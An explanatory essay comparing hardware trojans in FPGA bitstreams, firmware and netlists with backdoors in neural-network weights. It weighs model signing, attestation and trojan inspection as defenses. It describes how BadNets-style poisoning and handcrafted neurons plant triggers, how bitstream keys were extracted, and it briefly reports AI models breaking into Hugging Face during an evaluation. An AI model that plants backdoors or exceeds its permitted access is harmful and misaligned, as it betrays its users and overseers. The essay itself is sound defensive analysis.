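# FPGA bitstreams, firmware blobs and hardware trojans as precedents for opaque model weights

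## What bitstreams, firmware, netlists and model weights have in common

A modern AI system's behavior depends mainly on its weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. Anyone with the weights file can see every number in it, but nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code and say what the system will do. Hardware engineers have dealt with files like this for decades. A bitstream configures a programmable chip, firmware is the binary program inside a device such as a disk drive, and a netlist describes the wiring of a circuit block bought from an outside supplier. All three determine how a machine behaves, and buyers often get them without the human-readable design behind them. Someone could hide a malicious change in any of them that does nothing until a particular condition occurs. Engineers call such a change to a circuit a hardware trojan. The equivalent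 in a neural network is a backdoor, behavior hidden in the weights that appears only under a condition the attacker chose.

To address this risk, chip and firmware engineers use digital signatures, search for trojans, rebuild from source, and isolate parts they cannot check. How much of this practice suits model weights depends on how closely weights resemble bitstreams, firmware and netlists.

### The four artifacts

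An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuit the customer defines after manufacture. It contains many small lookup tables and a grid of wires with programmable switches between them. A *bitstream* is the file of bits that configures both. It contains the lookup table entries, the switch settings, starting values for the on-chip memory, and instructions for the circuit that loads it (Krenn 2023, *FPGA Bitstream Encryption*). Most FPGAs lose their configuration when powered off, so they reload the bitstream from separate storage at every start. Designers describe the circuit in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. The chip vendor's software turns that description into logic gates (synthesis), assigns the gates to positions and connects them (place-and-route), and writes out the bitstream (FPGARelated, *Bitstream*).

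A *firmware blob* is a binary program for a device, shipped without its source code. The device maker's programmers write the source, a compiler translates it into machine instructions, and a small processor inside the disk drive, network card or modem runs them. It is the closest of the four artifacts to ordinary software.

A *netlist* is the list of a circuit's gates and the connections between them. Synthesis produces it, and layout tools turn it into the geometric patterns that a foundry, a chip factory, prints in silicon. The finished chip is the netlist in physical form, and no processor runs the netlist itself. Many ready-made circuit blocks, or "cores", reach the buyer only as a binary netlist, according to *Hardware Trojans* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2011), a review for Australia's defense science agency.

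*Weights* are the learned numbers (parameters) of a neural network. A developer chooses the architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of layers, and a training program adjusts the numbers on a large body of data until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Graphics processors or similar chips then execute the model, mostly by multiplying and adding. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the work of one layer as

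a<sub>i</sub> = φ(w<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i−1</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>)

where a<sub>i−1</sub> is the output of the layer before, w<sub>i</sub> holds the weights, b<sub>i</sub> holds the biases (a constant for each neuron, stored in the same file) and φ is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. People wrote the code for the bitstream, the firmware and the netlist. Nobody wrote the function that the weights compute, which is one reason for the dispute over whether weights count as software at all.

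### A trojan in sixteen bits

A lookup table stores the output for every combination of its inputs. In the first FPGA, the XC2064, 8 bits of memory were enough for any logic function of three inputs, according to *Reverse-engineering the first FPGA chip, the XC2064* (2020). A four-input table needs 16 bits. In AMD's *Primitive*, the reference page for such a table in two of the company's chip families, bit 0 is the output when all inputs are off, and bit 15 is the output when all are on.

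Suppose the table should compute a four-way AND, which outputs 1 only if all four inputs are 1. Then bit 15 is 1 and the rest are 0, which is 0x8000 in hexadecimal. Changing bit 0 to 1 gives 0x8001, and the table then also outputs 1 when all four inputs are 0. If the output unlocks a door when four separate checks pass, the door now also opens when all four fail.

This one-bit change has the two parts of every trojan. The *trigger* is the condition that activates it, here all four inputs being 0. The *payload* is what the change does once activated, here outputting 1 where the design calls for 0. A tester who tries all 16 input combinations will find it.

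An artificial neuron can do the same kind of work. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, set the parameters of single neurons by hand so that each acts as an AND, OR or NOT gate. For four inputs that are each 0 or 1, give every input a weight of 1, set the bias to −3 and apply ReLU:

y = max(0, x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> + x<sub>4</sub> − 3)

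With all four inputs on, the sum is 4 and the neuron outputs 1. With three on, it outputs 0. With fewer, the result is negative and ReLU sets it to 0, so the neuron computes the same function that 0x8000 encodes.

The AND was the intended function of the lookup table, but in a neural network it can detect a trigger. The neuron's four inputs could be four pixels in the corner of an image, with a large weight on the connection from the neuron to the score for "speed limit". Whenever all four pixels are lit, that score jumps and the network reports a speed-limit sign. The four lit pixels are the trigger and the raised score is the payload. On every other image the neuron outputs zero and the network behaves as before. Since AND, OR and NOT together can express any logical condition, an attacker with enough spare neurons can make the trigger as elaborate as they like.

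The two devices differ in how many outputs a single change can affect. Each bit in the table controls the output for only one input combination, but when the neuron's bias is raised from −3 to −2, five of the 16 combinations produce a nonzero output. In a large model, a neuron's inputs come from earlier layers, so the effect of a single number depends on a great many others.

Sixteen tests sufficed because there were four inputs. Each further input doubles the count, so a circuit with *n* inputs needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> tests. At a billion tests a second, testing a circuit with 32 inputs takes about four seconds, and testing one with 64 takes about 585 years. Circuits with memory need even more tests, since the output may depend on earlier inputs and the trigger can be a sequence. Exhaustive testing is also impractical for neural networks. The digit images that Gu and colleagues used measure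 28 by 28 pixels, and even if every pixel were pure black or white, there would be about 10<sup>236</sup> possible images.

Random testing works only against triggers that random inputs often set off, and the attacker chooses how rare the trigger is. A trigger that needs specific values on four input bits will fire in about one random test in 16, however many other inputs the circuit has, but one that needs specific values on 64 bits will in practice never fire.

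### Five points of comparison

Whether a practice carries over from one artifact to another depends largely on five things: whether an outsider can read every bit, whether a specification exists, whether there is a trusted reference, whether anyone can rebuild the artifact, and how cheaply a buyer can test it. A trusted reference, which chip engineers call "golden", is a copy, design or base model known to be clean.

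| | Bitstream | Firmware blob | Netlist | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can an outsider read every bit?** | Yes, unless the owner encrypts it; the meaning of some bits is unpublished | Usually, after extraction from the device | Yes as a file; in a finished chip only with great effort | Yes, if the developer releases them; single numbers mean little |
| **Is there a specification?** | Yes, the circuit description | In part: source code, manuals, protocols | Yes, the circuit description | Partial for a narrow task; no full one for a general-purpose model |
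| **Is there a trusted reference?** | Often, the owner's own build | Sometimes, an earlier or official release | Often for one's own design, seldom for a bought core | Seldom; at best the base model of a fine-tune (a model made by further training) |
| **Can anyone rebuild it?** | Yes, with the design code and the vendor's tools | Yes, with the source and the same compiler | Yes, with the design code and tools | Only with the data, the code and the computing budget |
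| **How cheap is testing?** | Cheap, on the chip or in simulation | Moderate; needs the device or an emulator | Slow in simulation, fast on a finished chip | Cheap per input, but the right output is often unclear |

Someone can read every bit of a bitstream without knowing what the bits do. F4PGA's *Bitstream format*, from a community effort to document these files, describes the commands that start up one family of chips. Its entry for a write to register 0x13 reads: "No idea what this does yet." *Recent Advances in FPGA Reverse Engineering* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) surveys the tools for turning bitstreams back into circuits. One tool was highly accurate, but only for a single small chip family. Of three tools for the more widespread Xilinx chips, two had low accuracy, and the third recovered every type of block but took a long time. The missing information does exist in the vendor's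 files. The file formats for model weights, by contrast, are public, and any programmer can load the numbers, but nobody, including the company that trained the model, has a manual explaining what each number does.

The specification matters most, because an engineer who has both a netlist and a description of the intended circuit can use formal equivalence checking, in which software proves that the two give the same output for every input without trying each input. A 64-input circuit that would take centuries to test exhaustively may take minutes to check this way. Beaumont and colleagues judged most custom chips too large for either exhaustive testing or formal verification, and thought many trojans would probably never be found. The obstacle there is the size of the chips. The engineer still knows what the netlist *should* compute, so a single wrong output proves a fault.

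A general-purpose language model has no such standard. Its developer can list tasks it should perform and requests it should refuse, and can score it on thousands of questions, but nobody can write down the correct response to every possible prompt, so equivalence checking has nothing to compare the model against. A wrong answer is also weak evidence of sabotage. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) points out that a neural network computes approximately and that users tolerate an occasional mistake, so an input that produces an error is not necessarily malicious. In the BadNets experiments, even the digit classifier with no backdoor misread about one image in 200. If a backdoored classifier misreads a particular image, a tester cannot tell from that alone whether the backdoor caused the error.

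Liu and colleagues also observed that the buyer of a network usually can't build it independently, even with the data, and so has no golden part to compare it with. A chip buyer may lack one too, particularly for a third-party core, but a company that sends its own design to a foundry at least has the design.

### Who could make the change

The same malicious change can come from several hands, and a defense against one may be useless against another.

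The *designer*, or for weights the *trainer*, has the most freedom. In hardware this may be an employee or the supplier of a core. For neural networks, Gu and colleagues model a deal between a user and a trainer. The user specifies the architecture, sends the training data, and accepts the returned parameters only if their accuracy on a held-out validation set reaches a threshold. The trainer may add false examples to the data, alter the training settings or set the parameters by hand. The validation set contains ordinary images without the trigger, so the user's check cannot reveal the backdoor.

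A *tool supplier* can corrupt an honest design. In *Malicious LUT*, Krieg, Wolf and Jantsch (2016) built a trojan that such a supplier could plant. The circuit matches its specification, and so passes simulation and formal proof, until the place-and-route tool writes the bitstream. After that the payload is always active. Desi Corbett, writing for Engineers Australia, reported one assessment that only an equivalence check between the final design and the bitstream would catch the trojan, and that only the FPGA maker could build the checker when the format is unpublished. Researchers later caught it at the bitstream level, in *Proof-Carrying Hardware Versus the Stealthy Malicious LUT Hardware Trojan*. Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner then circumvented bitstream-level verification in *Malicious Routing*. The corresponding tool for firmware is the compiler, and for weights it is the training software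 or the program that converts a finished model from one format to another.

The *manufacturer* makes the physical part. A foundry can add gates to a layout before it makes the chip, and a factory can write altered firmware into a device. For weights, the manufacturer is whoever makes the processor that runs them. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) considered an attacker at the foundry, or at a supplier of cores, who targets a chip with a trained network built in. They add that a government might press a foundry or designer to cooperate. They made a digit classifier assign a chosen input to a chosen class by altering the circuits of, on average, 0.03% of the neurons in one hidden layer, and the classifier's results on the test data did not reveal the change. They left the weights unaltered, so inspecting the weight file alone would not have exposed the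 attack.

The last party is the *distributor*, anyone who stores or transmits the file between maker and user. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of trained networks, where a listing could give a model's hash, a short fingerprint for detecting changes to the file. One well-liked model's hash did not match the available file, and none of the model's 24 comments mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspected an innocent update. Another 22 listings gave no hash. An attacker could also edit the collection's wiki page to link to a backdoored model and give the correct hash for that model.

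### From chips to networks

Concern about malicious circuits goes back at least to the early 1990s, but Beaumont and colleagues wrote in 2011 that most of the research had been done in the previous five years. The concern arose because chip factories were too expensive for most companies, which sent their designs abroad, bought cores from one another and relied on outside tools. By 2017 people using neural networks were in a similar position. Training took weeks on expensive machines, so many users outsourced it or started from somebody else's model.

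BadNets appeared in August of that year. Siddharth Garg, who co-wrote it, came from hardware security. His research group's page at NYU, *Hardware Security*, describes earlier work on splitting a chip between foundries so that none sees the whole design, and on chips whose results others can verify by cryptographic proof. In BadNets, the user chooses the architecture, so the attacker may not add neurons or layers and can change only the weights. Similarly, an FPGA's silicon is fixed before the bitstream is loaded.

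Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data by adding images that carried the trigger and had wrong labels. In one digit experiment, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner. The backdoored network misread 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor, and it gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of images with the trigger. For American road signs, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. Accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 89.3%, and the network labeled 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In another version of the sign network, whose backdoor gave random wrong labels, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was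 present, much like the hand-built AND neuron, although these had formed during training without anyone designing them.

Two months later, Liu and colleagues explicitly compared neural networks with chips in *Neural Trojans*. They imagined a system designer buying a trained network from a vendor, as one buys a core, and called a function hidden in it a neural trojan because, like a hardware trojan, it leaves nearly all outputs correct and acts only in rare conditions. Some researchers, including Ramesh Karri, went on to work in both fields. IEEE CEDA's *Ramesh Karri* mentions his tutorials on trustworthy hardware, and a publication list at NYU shows that he wrote *NNoculation* (2021), on catching BadNets, with Garg, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and others. The US government also took up the trojan vocabulary in IARPA's *TrojAI*, an intelligence research program on detecting backdoors in finished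 models.

Gu and colleagues drew their remedies from software. They wanted model repositories to require digital signatures, and they called for research into detecting backdoors, which they expected to be hard. There are now four views on what to do. The first is that users should authenticate the file, using a cryptographic check that it comes from a given key holder and has not changed, and have the device attest in a signed report to which model it loaded. The second is that users should inspect the weights for backdoors, as chip engineers inspect a part for trojans. The third is that developers should provide the training data and code so that someone else can rebuild the model and compare. The fourth is that an unverified model should be limited in what it can do, because a backdoor may get past every check.

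## First view: authenticate the file and attest to what was loaded

Before installing an operating system update, a phone checks that the maker's signature is valid. It does not search the program for hidden functions. On the first view, users should treat model weights the same way, because they can confirm who issued a file and that it is unchanged without understanding its contents.

The issuer computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hash and verify the signature. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the check fails, and an attacker without the private key cannot make a valid signature for the altered file.

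This approach suits weights, which usually lack both a full specification and a trusted reference. A signature check needs neither, and it gives a yes or no for a file of any size. In the Caffe Model Zoo, an attacker could post a backdoored model together with its correct hash, since anyone can compute a hash. A signature check would have closed this gap because only the developer can sign in the developer's name.

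Engineers who already record the hash of everything they download often ask what a signature adds. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, answers that a recorded hash shows only that the file has not changed since the user first fetched it, not that the first copy was the right one. The difference becomes apparent only when somebody breaks into a build server or swaps a file on a mirror.

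### How a chip protects its bitstream

An FPGA reloads its bitstream from storage, so anyone who can write to that storage can change the circuit. FPGA vendors responded around 2000 with bitstream encryption. On the widely used Xilinx 7-series, encryption works in three steps.

1. **Storing the key.** The designer writes a secret key into the FPGA through its debugging port. The chip first clears its memory, and afterwards nobody can read the key back, according to Gigerl's slides *FPGA Bitstream Encryption* (2022). The key can go into battery-backed memory, which loses it when the power fails, or into eFuses, which hold it permanently and cannot be changed.
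2. **Preparing the file.** The vendor's software computes an authentication code, called an HMAC, from the configuration data and a second secret key. Someone without that second key cannot compute the right code for altered data. The software then encrypts the data, the code and the second key together, using the AES-256 cipher.
3. **Loading it.** At power-up, a circuit inside the FPGA decrypts the file, recomputes the code and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the chip resets. The chip also blocks the function that normally lets engineers read a loaded design back out.

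An HMAC authenticates a file as a signature does, but the same secret key both creates and checks it. Anyone who extracts the key from a device can therefore produce files that the device will accept. If a manufacturer uses one key for a whole product line, every unit in that line will accept them too.

Moradi, Barenghi and colleagues (2011), in *On the Vulnerability of FPGA Bitstream Encryption against Power Analysis Attacks*, extracted such keys from an older family, the Virtex-II Pro. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it is processing. They measured it during a single power-up, while the chip decrypted its bitstream, and recovered all three of the cipher's keys with a modest amount of computation. Xilinx had said the encryption could thwart even most attacks by well-funded intelligence agencies. An attacker with the keys could also alter the design, because the only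 integrity check the paper describes is a 16-bit checksum. It catches accidental errors, but anyone can recompute it for a changed file.

The 7-series had a real authentication code, but it failed for another reason. In 2020, *The Unpatchable Silicon*, by Ender, Moradi and Paar, described a flaw now known as Starbleed. The chip acted on commands in the encrypted file before checking the authentication code. By altering the file, attackers could make the chip copy a small piece of the decrypted design into a register that anyone could read, even after the chip had detected the tampering and reset itself. Repeating this recovered the whole design, which took 3 hours and 42 minutes for one mid-sized chip. The attack needed only access to the chip's configuration port, and no measuring equipment. The encrypted file also contained the key for the authentication code, so attackers could then write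 their own bitstreams and the chip would accept them as genuine.

Ender and colleagues told Xilinx about the flaw on 24 September 2019. The next day, Xilinx confirmed the flaw and that it could not be patched without changing the silicon. Ruhr University Bochum (2020) said the gap "can only be closed by replacing the chip". The 7-series brought in about 35% of Xilinx's revenue at the time, and FPGAs stay in service for decades. The attack did not work on the newer UltraScale chips, which appear to check each block of data as it arrives.

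*Patching FPGAs* (Puschner, Becker and colleagues, 2024) examines what an attacker can do once bitstream protection is missing or broken. The researchers inserted four circuits into the finished bitstream of OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip that stores keys and encrypts data, using parts of the FPGA that the design had left empty. One circuit recorded the secret encryption key and sent it out through the debugging port. Another waited for a trigger and then replaced a block of encrypted output with the secret key, encrypted so that only the attacker could read it. The automated steps took between 83 seconds and about eight minutes. The largest of the four changes altered about 4 KiB of a 9.3 MiB file, or 0.04%, and OpenTitan otherwise kept working. OpenTitan's public source code made it easier to find the right wires, but Puschner and colleagues think a closed design would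 only have slowed them down.

Neither attack broke the cipher, so neither counts against authentication in principle. One chip leaked its keys through its power supply, and the other acted on data before verifying it. Model weights are usually checked by ordinary software, which its maker can patch. A closer parallel to Starbleed would be a flaw in the processors that attest to which model they have loaded, since part of the attestation mechanism is also fixed in silicon.

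### Signed firmware, measured boot and remote attestation

Firmware makers mostly use public-key signatures. The device holds only the maker's public key, often in memory that nobody can rewrite, so an attacker who takes the device apart learns nothing that helps to forge an update. In *secure boot*, each program checks the signature on the next one before starting it. A program built into the chip checks the boot loader, which then checks the operating system.

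A signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the signed file. An attacker can therefore install an old, correctly signed release and exploit a flaw that the maker has since fixed. *Rollback protection* prevents this. The device keeps a minimum version number in a counter that can only go up, and refuses anything older. The same attack would work with weights. If a developer withdraws a model after finding a backdoor in it, its signature stays valid, and a user who checks only the signature will accept the file.

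Secure boot stops a bad program from starting. *Measured boot* stops nothing and keeps a record instead. A small security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module, has registers that software cannot set to a chosen value. Software can only extend them, by the rule

R<sub>new</sub> = H(R<sub>old</sub> ∥ H(component))

where H is a hash function and ∥ joins two strings of bits end to end. Suppose the register starts at 0 and the machine loads a boot loader and then an operating system. The values are

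R<sub>1</sub> = H(0 ∥ H(boot loader))
R<sub>2</sub> = H(R<sub>1</sub> ∥ H(operating system))

Each component measures the next one before running it. If someone has altered the boot loader, R<sub>1</sub> changes, and so does every later value. Malicious code that runs afterwards cannot restore the register's expected value, because it would have to find an input that makes H produce that particular output. Loading the same components in a different order also gives a different result. A model's weights can be the last component in the chain, and the final value then depends on every number in the file.

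*Remote attestation* lets someone elsewhere check the record. For example, a bank's server can check what one of the bank's machines is running by sending it a fresh random number, the challenge. The machine's security chip signs the challenge and its register values with a key that never leaves the chip. The server verifies the signature, confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent, and compares the register values with those of approved software. Without the challenge, a compromised machine could resend a report it had made before the attack. However, attestation describes only what the machine loaded, and the registers do not change if an attacker later alters a program in memory.

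The US standards institute NIST built its guidelines for platform firmware, SP 800-193 (2018), around three tasks. A device should protect its firmware by accepting only authenticated updates, detect corruption, and recover by restoring a good copy. A system that loads model weights can do the same by accepting only signed models, hashing the file again at each load, and keeping an earlier release to restore. Recovery assumes that the earlier release is clean, which it will be after a transmission error but may not be if the training data contained a backdoor.

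The scheme depends on keeping the private keys secret. In 2023 a ransomware group published files it had stolen from the computer maker MSI. The security firm Binarly found that they included private keys for signing MSI's firmware and keys for Boot Guard, Intel's mechanism for checking the first firmware a PC runs. Boot Guard relies on a fingerprint of the manufacturer's key, which the manufacturer burns permanently into each machine. MSI therefore could not replace the Boot Guard keys in computers it had already sold.

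### Signing models

Until recently, developers who wanted to sign a model had to devise their own method. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a program for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) presents it as suitable for models of any format and size. A standard file format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), followed in June.

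A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. If only the weights were signed, an attacker could change the other files without invalidating the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS therefore uses a manifest that lists every file with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. To verify the model, a user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the list.

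Developers can sign a model with keys they already have or through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an ordinary login instead of a long-lived key. Either way, the user has to decide whose signature to accept, because an attacker can validly sign a backdoored model under their own name. The Sigstore version of the verification command therefore takes the expected signer's identity as an input.

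Developers can also sign statements about more than the file's integrity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes that they sign claims about how they produced a model, which inputs they used, and how the model scored on a given test. A user who trusts the signer can then believe the claim, and can stop trusting the signer if the claim turns out to be false. The signature proves who made the claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true. Whether anyone can prove how a model was trained is a harder question, which belongs with the case for rebuilding.

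Developers have started to sign their models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs each model automatically during upload. This spares authors extra work, but it may prove less than a signature made at the end of training. If a hub signs whatever arrives through an account, a model uploaded with a stolen password gets the same signature as a genuine one.

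*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, July 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on clusters of servers. In the usual setup, a helper program downloads the weights when a server starts, after the cluster has finished its security checks. Those checks cover the software but not the model, so if someone has broken into the storage site or redirected the link, the server still starts and runs whatever it downloaded. Teams can avoid this by packaging the model as a container image, a format for which signature checks already exist, but most do not. For them, verifying a model's signature is still a manual step.

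The time hashing takes is a poor excuse for skipping it. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, although a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53%. The largest test file was 140 GB, the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, and took 40.7 minutes to fetch from storage. That is about 57 MB a second, slow enough for a processor to hash the data easily as it arrives. Hashing is harder for models of a terabyte or more, particularly if a developer wants to check and sign them again after each stage of production. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on graphics processors and arranging the hashes in a tree, so that a change to one part does not require hashing everything again.

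Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's download helper verify signatures itself. The check would still happen only once, at startup, so another program with access to the same storage could alter the file between the check and its use. Starbleed came from a similar gap, except that the chip acted on the data before checking it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying the model immediately before loading it from disk into memory, which leaves less time for tampering.

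A larger problem is that many people do not run the file that the developer signed. To fit a model on a laptop, they use a *quantized* copy, in which someone, usually a third party, has rounded the weights to about 4 bits each. This changes every byte of the weights, so the developer's signature no longer applies. Whoever did the rounding can sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) that a signature on a backdoored copy is just as valid as one on an honest copy. They studied 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and found none that recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and compare the results. They want the quantizer to sign a list of everything that went into the conversion, including the hash of the original weights. An outsider could then check the copy, but only by redoing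 the conversion.

Firmware rarely has this problem, because the maker ships the exact binary that the device runs. For weights, a signature provides the most assurance when the developer or a single operator controls the file from training to use, and the least when hobbyists and small companies download compressed copies from strangers.

### Attested inference

Someone who uses a model over the internet does not have the file, so they cannot check its signature. They must trust the operator's claim that the server runs the advertised model and not an altered or cheaper one. *Attested inference* applies remote attestation to this case.

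It relies on confidential computing, a feature of recent server processors and some graphics processors. The hardware sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the server's owner cannot read or change. The hardware measures the serving program as it starts, and that program hashes the weights as it loads them. The user's software sends a fresh challenge and receives a signed report with both measurements. If they match the published values, the user's software encrypts the request so that only that environment can read it. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, a phone similarly sends requests only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log.

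Most of what developers built for weights in 2026 protects the model's provider rather than the customer running it. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, September 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the intended use, in which a company wants to run a provider's confidential model on its own machines, near its own records, and the provider wants only an approved program to be able to use the weights. Under the standard, the provider's release conditions travel with the model, and the weights become usable only after the serving program has passed attestation. The public demonstration used synthetic evidence, not reports from real chips.

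KServe shows the same order of priorities. It already supports encrypted models that only a trusted execution environment can decrypt, while Kliukovkin's design for verifying signatures was still under review in July. The same hardware can serve both purposes, because an environment that proves to a provider that it is safe to release the weights can also prove to a user which weights it loaded. But providers have the stronger commercial reason to pay for it, so users may have to ask for that proof.

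Attestation identifies the file and the program, but it does not establish that the same weights will give the same answers on every machine.

### A valid signature on a backdoored model

The main objection to the first view is that a signature is still valid if the model was already backdoored when the developer signed it. Google (2025), which argues for model signing, says that signing protects every user, assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. In BadNets, the attacker trained the road-sign classifier, so a signature would have confirmed that it came from the company that sabotaged it.

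The objection applies to firmware too, but it is stronger for weights. A firmware maker can review the source code before signing a program, whereas a model developer signs a file that its own engineers cannot read. If an outsider has slipped poisoned examples into the training data, the developer will sign the resulting model in good faith. The signature then shows only that the developer's training produced the file, but a user may take it to mean that the developer has checked the model and found it safe.

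How much a signature helps therefore depends on who makes the change.

| Who makes the change | Does the developer's signature expose it? | Does attestation help a remote user? |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer, or someone who poisoned the data | No | No |
| Insider who swaps the file between training and signing | Only if the developer also signs at the end of training | No |
| Third party who quantizes or converts the model | It shows that the file is not the developer's, but not whether the conversion was honest | It shows which converted file the server loaded |
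| Hub, mirror or network | Yes, if the user checks | Yes, if the user knows the right hash |
| Operator of the server | Not to a remote user | Yes |
| Maker of the processor | No | No, since the report relies on that maker |

The last row covers attacks like the one by Clements and Lao, who changed the circuits and left the weights alone.

Defenders of signing accept the first row and make three points in reply. One is that signing keeps the many people who handle a file after its developer from altering it undetected. The Coalition for Secure AI says it completely eliminates the risk from a malicious or compromised distributor. That claim is too strong while so few users check signatures, but the risk is real. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, the largest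 site for sharing models, during an evaluation. An intruder who can alter files on such a site could reach many users at once. If those users verified signatures, the intruder would also need the developers' keys.

A signature also identifies a responsible party. A developer who signs a model cannot later deny having released it, and customers can stop accepting that developer's models. This works best for companies with a reputation to lose. It does less for the compressed copies that people download most. The 198 repositories in Liu and Tsai's sample came from 61 publishers. A signature from an unknown account leaves a victim little recourse.

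Third, attestations can help investigators after someone discovers an attack. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software. Attackers first took over the project's automated release process, so the malicious versions came out with valid attestations. This is the objection in practice, and the attestations did not protect anyone who installed those versions. The attackers then uploaded a second batch using a leaked password-like token, and those files had no attestation. This difference let investigators tell the two batches apart and recognize that the attackers had got in two different ways.

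Signatures also make recall possible. A signed hash identifies one release, so when a developer withdraws a model, operators can search their records for that hash and use attestation to prove that a server has stopped using the model. Rollback protection would keep the withdrawn version from being reinstalled. Recall is harder once a model's weights are public. Copies keep working for anyone who does not check, and every fine-tuned or quantized version has a different hash, although any backdoor may have survived in it. To find these derivatives, users need signed records of which base model each one came from.

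These are good reasons to sign every model, and signing takes very little effort. But a signature doesn't protect against a malicious trainer or poisoned training data, and a recall can begin only after somebody has found the backdoor.

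## Second view: inspect the part for a trojan, as chip engineers do

If someone at a foundry adds a trojan to a customer's design, the altered chips arrive with the same paperwork as genuine ones, so the buyer has to examine the chips themselves. According to *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, the US Department of Defense first discussed this danger publicly in 2005. Engineers have been working on inspection methods since then.

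On the second view, people who use model weights should inspect them for backdoors, as chip engineers inspect parts for trojans, even if the signature is valid. Only examining the weights or the model's behavior could reveal a backdoor before it acts.

Chip engineers look for a trojan by running tests chosen to set it off, measuring the chip's power consumption or radio emissions, photographing its circuits with an electron microscope, or searching the netlist for suspicious logic.

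### Tests aimed at rare signals

The trigger of a trojan typically watches several signals inside the circuit and fires when all of them have unusual values at once. Suppose it watches *k* independent signals, which take the required values with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>k</sub> in a random test. The chance that one test fires the trigger is the product of these probabilities, so the expected number of tests until it fires is

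E = 1 / (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>k</sub>)

With four signals that each take the required value in one test out of 100, E is 10<sup>8</sup>. Running that many tests takes a tenth of a second at a billion tests a second. With eight such signals, E is 10<sup>16</sup> and the tests take about 116 days. With twelve, they take about 32 million years. The attacker needs only about one more gate for each extra signal.

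In *MERO*, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues tried to improve on random testing by looking for inputs that produce many rare values at once. They didn't look for the trigger itself, because even a circuit of 451 gates has room for about 10<sup>11</sup> different trojans with up to four trigger signals. Their method has three steps.

1. Simulate the clean netlist on 100,000 random inputs and list the rare signals, meaning those that take one of their two values in at most 20% of tests.
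2. Start with the random inputs that produced the most rare values. Flip the bits of each input one at a time, and keep a flip if it produces more rare values than before.
3. Stop when every rare signal has taken its rare value at least *N* times. Chakraborty and colleagues mostly used *N* = 1,000.

If one trigger signal takes its rare value *N* times and the others vary independently of it, the trigger fires about N × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>k</sub> times. With *N* = 1,000 and four signals that each have a 0.2 probability of taking their rare value, the trigger fires about eight times, so the tests will very likely set off the trojan. If each probability is 0.01 instead, the expected number of firings drops to 0.001, and the tests will almost certainly miss the trojan.

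Chakraborty and colleagues tried the method on eight standard circuits with up to 6,500 signals, using randomly generated trojans. With about 14,500 tests per circuit, they exposed 94% of trojans with two trigger signals and 83% of those with four. By comparison, 100,000 random tests exposed 88% and 72%, and the tests that manufacturers use to find defects, such as a wire stuck at 0, exposed 58% and 13%. About one in nine of the four-signal trojans fired undetected because the wrong value never reached an output that the tester could see.

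These figures probably overstate how well the method works. A signal counted as rare if it took its unusual value in up to one test out of five, and a program picked the trigger signals at random. A real attacker would pick the rarest signals and use more of them, and the tests caught a smaller share of trojans as the number of trigger signals rose. The tester also needs a clean netlist, both to find the rare signals and to know the correct outputs.

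### Fingerprints of power and radio emissions

A dormant trojan still draws current, and some of its transistors switch while it waits for the trigger. Engineers can therefore look for it without setting off the payload. *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007), by Dakshi Agrawal and others, introduced this approach. The inspector runs the same inputs on a few chips from a batch and records their power consumption, temperature or radio emissions as a fingerprint of the design. The inspector then takes those chips apart to confirm they are clean, and compares the rest of the batch with the fingerprint. In simulations, Agrawal and colleagues detected trojans between a thousand and ten thousand times smaller than the main circuit.

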